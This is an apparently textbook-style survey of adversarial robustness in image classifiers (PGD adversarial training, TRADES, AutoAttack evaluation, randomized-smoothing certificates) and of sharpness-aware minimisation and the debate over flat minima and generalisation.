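With weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower the margin by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. An image with a margin of 0.4 therefore keeps its label, but an image with a margin of 0.2 can lose it.

The same formula shows why invisible changes can do so much damage. Suppose all 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier have size 0.01. At ε = 8/255, the worst change lowers the margin by 0.96. A change of the same size with random signs typically moves the margin by only about 0.017, because the effects on individual inputs mostly cancel. Testing a classifier on noisy photographs therefore reveals little about how it will perform under attack.

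### Adversarial training

Deep networks have no such formula, so the training program has to search for the worst change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over the weights θ of an average of maxima:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the change that makes the loss L largest for the current network. The outer minimum is the engineer's, choosing weights for which even that loss is small. (Sharpness-aware minimisation has the same structure, but with worst-case changes to the weights.)

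For the inner problem they use projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each input number.
3. Move every number by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball, which for the ℓ∞ norm means setting any number that has moved by more than ε to the nearest permitted value.
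5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

For example, the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and b = 0 has a margin of 0.4 on the input (0.5, 0.6) with label +1. The attack starts at this input with α = 0.04. The first step moves to (0.46, 0.64) and the second to (0.42, 0.68), lowering the margin to 0.28 and then 0.16. The third step reaches (0.38, 0.72), which is outside the ball of radius 0.1, so the projection moves it back to (0.4, 0.7). The margin there is 0.1, which equals the worst value given by the formula.

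In a deep network, PGD may find only a local maximum of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team concluded that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better than PGD, but accepted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

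Adversarial training runs this attack on every batch of images and then updates the weights using the attacked images as training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps of size 2/255 within the ball of radius 8/255. The trained network reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% on clean images for the same network after ordinary training.

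Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. A weaker attack needs less computation because it takes one large step instead of several small ones. At this radius, networks trained against it withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD predicted one class for every image, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

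### TRADES and its two terms

Mądry's objective gives the engineer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem in two. An attacker succeeds on an image either because the classifier was wrong already or because it was right but some point of the ball lies across a decision boundary. Robust error is therefore natural error plus what they call boundary error. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each:

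L(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises the largest difference that PGD can find between the model's output on the clean image and its output on an altered copy. With the usual choice of L, the second term amounts to a KL divergence between the two sets of label probabilities, which is the form *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses. This term doesn't depend on the true label, so training can also use unlabelled images. For the same reason, a model that ignores its input makes the second term zero, and only the first term prevents this trivial solution.

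Zhang and colleagues begin each PGD attack at a tiny random displacement from x. If the attack began at x′ = x, the two outputs would be identical, so the second term would be at its minimum, its gradient would be zero, and PGD would never move.

They measured the effect of the penalty weight on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, using a 20-step PGD attack for robust accuracy:

| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
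|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by more than it increases robust accuracy. These results depend on searching for the worst change. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier regulariser that instead compares each image with a randomly noisy copy. It kept 94.64% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 0.15%.

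Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs lie on a line cut into strips of width ε, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. But the true label also changes when an input crosses into the next strip, so robust error here penalises the perfect classifier for responding to changes that matter. The constant classifier has the lower robust error because the allowed input changes are too large for the task.

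### Weak attacks and standard tests

Many early defences achieved high robust accuracy only because they were tested against weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues list five defences for CIFAR-10 that hid the gradient from the attacker. Other researchers used stronger attacks and reduced the robust accuracy of these defences to 0%, 0%, 5%, 9% and 15%.

A defence can accidentally make its gradient unusable. Suppose a classifier gives two classes the scores 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all labels unchanged but lowers the second probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers most networks use and is rounded to zero. The gradient of the usual classification loss then becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the tester records the image as robust.

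Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model with this fault. Nearly all its gradient entries were zero, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective. They also blamed PGD's fixed step size, which testers often chose badly. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust:

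- A version of PGD begins with large steps, halves them when progress slows and then restarts from the best point found.
- A second copy of that attack uses a different loss, in which a difference between scores is divided by another difference. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged.
- An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack tries random changes and looks only at the model's outputs, so it works even when there is no usable gradient.

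AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models.

Adversarial training kept most of its reported robustness when retested. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, lists robust accuracies of 44.04% for a network trained by Mądry's method and 53.08% for TRADES, compared with 45.8% and 56.6% in the original papers. Four other published defences on the same leaderboard have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, despite clean accuracies around 90%. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with a testing toolkit, cites evidence that TRADES can also hide gradients under certain settings.

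A defence can score well on a fixed test just because it happens to suit that test. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of model it accepts, allows attacks designed for a particular defence, and records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One entry adds a neural ODE to an adversarially trained network, using Lyapunov stability, the theory behind the controllers in the previous section. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when testers crafted altered images on the original network and then gave them to the new model. The original network alone has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the neural ODE had mainly made the model harder to test.

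AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treats it as the standard tool.

### Robust accuracy now and what it costs

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained it with TRADES and ten-step PGD. These methods had hardly changed since 2019, but the network was much larger and they added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. A later method that modified this model had a reported robust accuracy of 75.28%, but a better attack reduced it to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, the best model has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

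Progress has since slowed or moved elsewhere. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from this leaderboard was newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* measures how much accuracy robust models lose on clean images, which papers rarely report against a proper baseline. It compares each robust model with the best ordinary classifier and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages, with losses in percentage points.

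| Test set and ball | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Loss against similar architecture | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

ImageNet is a collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. Comparing robust models with models of similar architecture is the fairer way to measure how much accuracy robust training loses on clean images, although about half of Bunzel's matches are approximate and the averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 95% or 96% for ordinary networks of the same family. Much of the early loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 has therefore been recovered by using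 far more data and computation, but the loss is still large on harder tasks.

### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

A new, stronger attack could lower all these robust accuracies. Certified bounds over whole regions, like those for controllers, would rule that out. They exist for image classifiers too, but have worked best on small networks. RobustBench lists a five-layer network that provably labels 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly throughout the ball, but it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

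Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead use an inference procedure that works with any classifier f. To label an image x, the procedure makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common label. This defines a new classifier, g, which gives x the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of x.

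We can prove how far an attacker must move x to change g's answer. Suppose f gives a noisy copy of x the leading label A with probability pA and the runner-up B with probability pB. Moving x by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ, so we need to bound how much this shift can lower the probability of A.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it has to consider the worst classifier that agrees with pA. That classifier would place A wherever the shift loses the most probability. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. Only the distance along δ then matters, and along that line the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The region for A must extend to a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x to have probability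 pA. After the image has moved a distance d towards that boundary, the probability of A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B has risen to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Because Φ is an increasing function, A must still lead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ. Solving for d gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change to this image with an ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter g's answer. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because a classifier consistent with them can change its answer just beyond R.

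A length of 0.64 could change a single colour value by 163 of its 255 steps. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a typical ImageNet picture, it comes to less than half a step each. The noise is about 300 times longer than the change it protects against, so f needs training on noisy images to recognise anything in them. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities but also hides the object, which lowers pA. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

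| Noise σ | Correct on clean images | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It first uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label. Then it draws 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and uses one minus this bound as pB. If the bound on pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains, giving no label and no radius. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

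Large radii require very many samples. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/n). With 100 copies, the bound is 0.933 and the radius is 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, so using a thousand times as many copies increases the radius only about two and a half times.

Getting a label without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can move a picture, within its certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The procedure may then often return no label, though the theorem still rules out a wrong one, apart from the small chance of sampling error.

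The certificate applies to g, not f. Any single image has zero probability under continuous noise, so f may misclassify a slightly altered image, or even x itself, while the vote over noisy copies remains correct. An engineer who certifies a set of images and then deploys f alone to save computing time has no guarantee.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

A valid certificate can still guarantee the wrong label, because a small change to a picture can alter what it shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes that leave the model's label the same. They call the underlying fault excessive invariance. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the opposite fault, in which a model responds to changes it should ignore.

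The experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Researchers commonly regarded MNIST as close to solved, and had trained models to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 or 0.4, meaning that each pixel could change by up to that amount. To turn an 8 into another digit, for example, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the ℓ∞ limit. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's 100 images and 88% of the handmade ones.

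One model was certified to label 87% of test digits correctly after any change within that radius. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the people on 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it defined the correct label as the one the image had before the change.

The robust training was at least partly the cause. On the program's images at radius 0.4 that people had given a new label, an undefended network agreed with that label 51% of the time, while five models built to be robust agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. These percentages are based on a few dozen images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models against different radii, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

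Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the fault because the test digits are so uniform. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4, though it has little to do with the shape of an 8. A model that relies on such clues can do well on both clean and attacked test images.

Choosing a better distance would help only to a limited extent. Under an ideal distance, every image with the same label as x would be closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

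A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since an attacker with slightly more than 0.5 could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Bartoldson and colleagues found a milder form of this problem at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. Some of these no longer showed anything clear, and 39% led most of the people to the same wrong label as the network.

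If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted from them that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of how much computation was used. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team and with an interest in the result. But if the estimate is roughly right, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy would have to disagree with people on several hundred of these images.

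Defenders of the ball reply that robustness within it is only a necessary condition, since a classifier should at least withstand changes too small to see. Mądry and colleagues called this kind of robustness a stepping stone and named better measures of visual similarity as a direction for future work. This is a good answer to the complaint that the ball is too small and leaves out rotations, blur and much else. But it fails when the ball contains images whose true label has changed, because a classifier does not need to ignore those changes.

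Training with a smaller radius can still have side effects on changes larger than that radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained at radius 0.2 was worse than an undefended one at detecting changes of 0.3 or more that turned one digit into another. A model trained against PGD at 0.3 has very little resistance to attacks at 0.4, so the protection does not extend beyond the training radius in the same way.

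Allowing other kinds of change during training seems to help a little. When Tramèr and colleagues let the training attack also rotate and shift the digits, the resulting models agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network. *RobustBench* has a separate ranking for common corruptions of photographs, which involve no attacker. For attacks that nobody anticipated during training, *Auto-ART* describes a recent method by Dai and colleagues that keeps training a model as new attacks appear, with a regulariser on the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. The survey also covers attacks on AI agents that act on what they see, where a successful change can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong label. For any of these sets of changes, someone still has to check that the permitted changes don't alter the correct answer. Small rotations are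 safe for most digits, but half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

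## Sharpness-aware minimisation and the search for flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for solutions whose loss stays low when the model's weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. Later processing often changes the weights, for example when engineers store them at lower precision. Most researchers, however, wanted this stability, called flatness, because they expected it to make models generalise better, which means making fewer errors on new data. SAM does reduce errors on many image tasks, but it is much less clear that flatness is the reason.

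### Flat and sharp minima

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly around it and flat if it rises slowly. At a minimum with curvature k, moving the weights a small distance d raises the loss by about ½kd². A move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by about 0.5 if it is 100. A network with many weights has different curvatures in different directions, so researchers usually report the largest curvature or the sum of them all.

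One argument for flat minima is that the training examples are only a sample, so the loss on new data has a slightly different shape. If the minimum of that loss lies 0.1 away from the training minimum, the trained weights have the extra loss just calculated, which is 0.005 for the flat minimum and 0.5 for the sharp one.

An older argument for flat minima, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s, is based on simplicity. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains that the weights at a flat minimum can be written at low precision without harming performance. Keeping the rise in loss below 0.005 requires a weight to be accurate to within 0.1 at curvature 1, but to within 0.01 at curvature 100, which takes another decimal digit. The flat solution therefore has a shorter description, and the argument is that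 simpler models should generalise better.

### Deriving the SAM step

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the principle into this objective:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

Here w is the list of all weights, ε is a change to them, and ρ is the radius of the ball of permitted changes. The sharpness at w is this maximum minus L(w). Adversarial training has the same form, but it changes the images instead of the weights.

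A theorem motivates this objective by showing that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the maximum above plus h(‖w‖²/ρ²), where h is some increasing function. Because h depends heavily on details of the proof, Foret and colleagues replaced that term with an ordinary penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖², so SAM does not minimise the bound itself.

Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long. For a small change, however, the loss is nearly linear:

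L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w)

The dot product is largest when ε points along the gradient and has the full length ρ, so the approximate worst change is

ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.

If the gradient is (3, 4), for example, its length is 5, and with ρ = 0.1 the worst change is (0.06, 0.08). Each training step then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at w on a batch of examples.
2. Move temporarily to w + ε.
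3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to w and update the weights with the second gradient.

An exact derivative would also account for how ε changes with w. Foret and colleagues dropped that term to save computation, and including it made the results worse in an initial experiment. Even so, SAM needs two gradient computations per step, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

An example with one weight shows how SAM avoids sharp minima. Suppose the loss is ½kw² and each update subtracts 0.01 times the gradient. At a sharp minimum, with k = 100, ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM instead uses the gradient at a point ρ = 0.1 further from the minimum, where the slope is steeper, so it overshoots and then jumps between 0.1 and −0.1, where the loss is 0.5. At a flatter minimum, with k = 1, SAM settles to within 0.001 of the minimum. In a network with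 many weights, jumps like those at k = 100 can move training out of a sharp region and into a flatter one.

### What the first experiments found

Foret and colleagues replaced ordinary training with SAM in image classifiers that other researchers had already tuned heavily. The table shows the percentage of test images each network misclassified. For ImageNet, it gives the best result across three training lengths.

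| Test set and network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |

SAM's extra computation does not explain these gains. On the CIFAR sets, ordinary training was allowed twice as many passes through the data as SAM. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 had an error of 18.5% after 200 passes with SAM and 20.9% after 400 passes without it, and the two runs took about the same amount of computation.

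SAM's advantage looked much larger when training labels were wrong. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly changed, SAM reached 77.9% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 26.2% for ordinary training. But *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found 69.92% for SAM and 68.35% for ordinary training in a similar test. It reported the maximum test accuracy, which probably hides the later decline as an ordinary network memorises wrong labels. If so, stopping early would give much of the same protection.

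SAM also found flatter minima. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

These experiments support the claims that SAM reduces errors and that it finds flatter minima, but they do not establish that flatness reduces the errors. One of the original results fits that explanation poorly. The theorem concerns a single worst change for the whole training set, whereas in practice the program computes a separate ε for each small group of examples. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give better accuracy, even though using them takes the method further from the theorem.

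### The rescaling argument

Three years before SAM, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the usual measures of sharpness can differ between networks that compute the same function with different weights. The argument uses the ReLU, a common network component that outputs max(0, z). Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant α multiplies its output by α, so we can multiply all the weights in one layer by α and divide those in the next layer by α without changing the function the network computes. The rescaled network therefore generalises equally well, but its sharpness can be very different.

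The smallest such network has two weights and outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Suppose it should output 1 for the input 1, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, and the largest curvature there is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Changing the weights by at most ρ = 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and about 0.5 at (10, 0.1), where adding 0.1 to the small weight doubles the output.

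Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature in such a network can be rescaled to an equivalent one whose largest curvature is as high as one likes. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many directions sharp at once. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, but that volume is infinite for every minimum they consider, so it cannot rank those minima.

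The argument proves that sharp solutions can generalise, but not that ordinary training finds these lopsided versions. Flatness might therefore still predict accuracy among the networks people train in practice. To test this, researchers needed a measure of flatness that rescaling doesn't affect.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues let each weight change in proportion to its size. Their adaptive sharpness replaces the ball ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ with

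Σ(εᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²,

so a weight of 10 may change 100 times as much as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight network, the permitted changes multiply w₁ and w₂ by the same factors whether the pair is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The worst rise in loss at ρ = 0.1 is then about 0.011 for both.

Their training method, adaptive SAM or ASAM, follows the same steps as SAM with a different temporary change. If gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, then

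εᵢ = ρwᵢ²gᵢ / √(Σwⱼ²gⱼ²).

Kwon and colleagues trained a set of networks with different settings and ranked them by sharpness and by generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new data and on training data. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version. On ImageNet, however, ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 76.39% with SAM to 76.63% with ASAM, compared with 75.79% with ordinary training. If flatness were the main cause of good generalisation, a measure that tracks the generalisation gap so much better might have improved accuracy by more than 0.24 percentage points.

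### Comparing sharpness and accuracy across many models

The correlation of 0.636 did not hold up more widely. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured adaptive sharpness in several large collections of models, using the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack to search for the worst change. They looked for either a strong correlation with test error or, failing that, good generalisation in the flattest models. They found neither:

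- Among 56 image models trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- A second collection contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one test, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

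Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10, where earlier work had found a link between sharpness and generalisation. Sharpness predicted test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), but not when ResNets trained with different augmentation were compared. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation between sharpness and test error, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

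Their explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. High learning rates lead to flatter minima and often help a ResNet that starts from random weights, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can destroy useful features the model already has, so the flatter models do worse.

Adaptive sharpness can also be lowered without changing any of a classifier's labels. Once the classifier labels all its training images correctly, multiplying its scores by a large constant brings both the loss and the measured sharpness close to zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with scores normalised to a fixed scale, but the correlations remained poor.

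A simple model suggests that no single measure of sharpness could work for all data. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two trained weights. With a suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum suits data in which many inputs matter about equally.

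These comparisons undermine flatness as a general explanation of any benefit from SAM. SAM may still help, because a weak correlation across many models does not rule out a real benefit from changing the training method.

### Flat solutions that memorise

The SAM objective rules out the simplest trivial solution, a network that gives the same poor answer whatever its weights. The maximum loss over the ball is never below L(w), so a solution with a high loss also has a high SAM objective, however flat it is. But the objective does not rule out a network that fits the training data perfectly and has learned nothing else.

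*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) constructs such a case. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The network is trained on 100 of the about a billion possible inputs. A two-layer network can solve the task with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. A network with 100 hidden units, each active for only one training example, can also fit the training data perfectly, but it outputs zero for every other input.

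If each hidden unit has a bias, a trainable constant added to its input, the correct solution and the memorising one are equally flat, as measured by the sum of the curvatures. When squared error is zero on every training example, this sum is twice the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Wen and colleagues prove a lower limit on that length, which here makes the sum at least 4√31, or about 22.3. Both solutions reach this limit, so no method can choose between them by this measure.

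They then trained four similar networks with a version of SAM that uses one example at a time and tends to reduce this sum. Two of the networks include a normalisation step that rescales the activity of the hidden units.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
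| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

When the network had a bias, SAM found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but that solution did much worse on new inputs. With layer normalisation, a solution that memorises the training data is again among the flattest, yet the network trained with SAM learned the rule almost perfectly, so something other than flatness must explain its success.

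These networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so we can't infer from them how often SAM would end in memorisation in practice. But they are counterexamples to the general claim that the flattest solutions generalise. The layer-normalisation result also shows that SAM's success on a task is not evidence that flatness caused it.

### Other explanations

SAM may also help by changing which features a network learns, not just by finding flat minima. Networks tend to rely on the easiest features, such as the grass behind a cow, and neglect harder ones, such as the cow's shape. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) proposes that SAM produces better representations of the harder features. This would explain why SAM helps on new tasks and unfamiliar kinds of data, where an easy feature may stop being useful.

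Newer work has also weakened the link between SAM and flatness. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that even in convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in, SAM can end at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, and that it can generalise poorly. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that some tasks call for sharp solutions. In their artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between two classes could make the minimum sharper even when the model generalised perfectly.

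Flatness still has defenders. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) accept that the largest curvature and the sum of curvatures can both be arbitrarily high in a network that generalises. They instead propose a "soft rank", which roughly counts the directions with substantial curvature. They prove that it captures the expected generalisation gap when, among other conditions, the model's confidence matches its actual accuracy, and they report good estimates in experiments. This is narrower than the original claim about flatness, and it concerns predicting the gap rather than explaining SAM. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also objects that explanations based on flatness ignore the size of the training set, although deep learning works well only with a lot of data.

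### Language models and resistance to later changes

SAM has been less successful at its original purpose in language models. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) finds it ineffective because training can lower the measured sharpness by changing the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, without learning a simpler function. Two modifications, one of which targets the function rather than the logits, restored the benefit at several model sizes. SAM's extra computation is another obstacle, and *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) is one of several attempts to reduce it.

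The most promising recent use of flat minima aims to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a language model on a new subject changes its weights and often makes it forget earlier abilities. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would forget less if fine-tuning started from a flatter point. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the original data should rise by about ½κ‖Δ‖², where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ.

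In one experiment, small models were trained with either SAM or AdamW, a standard training method, and then fine-tuned on computer code. For models with 60 million weights, compared at the same fine-tuning loss, the loss on the original data rose by about 0.1 after SAM and 0.5 after AdamW. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the AdamW models, and some were slightly worse.

In a larger test, Watts and colleagues used SAM only for a late stage of training OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The model's average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 after the standard recipe. Fine-tuning it on mathematics problems then caused 31% less forgetting, and reducing its weights to 4 bits did 40% less damage. SAM brought no improvement after fine-tuning on texts about music. Using SAM throughout training roughly doubles the computation, but in the small models,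 using it only for the last tenth of training kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to the computation.

Here the evidence for the stated reason is better. The curvature along the direction of fine-tuning was lower in the SAM models, and the formula served as a rough upper limit because it usually overestimated the forgetting. Watts and colleagues found that higher learning rates also reduced forgetting, which is consistent with the tendency of gradient descent with learning rate η to keep the largest curvature near or below 2/η. Shortening the final period in which training lowers the learning rate reduced forgetting too. Neither change requires SAM's second gradient, but both can make the original model worse.

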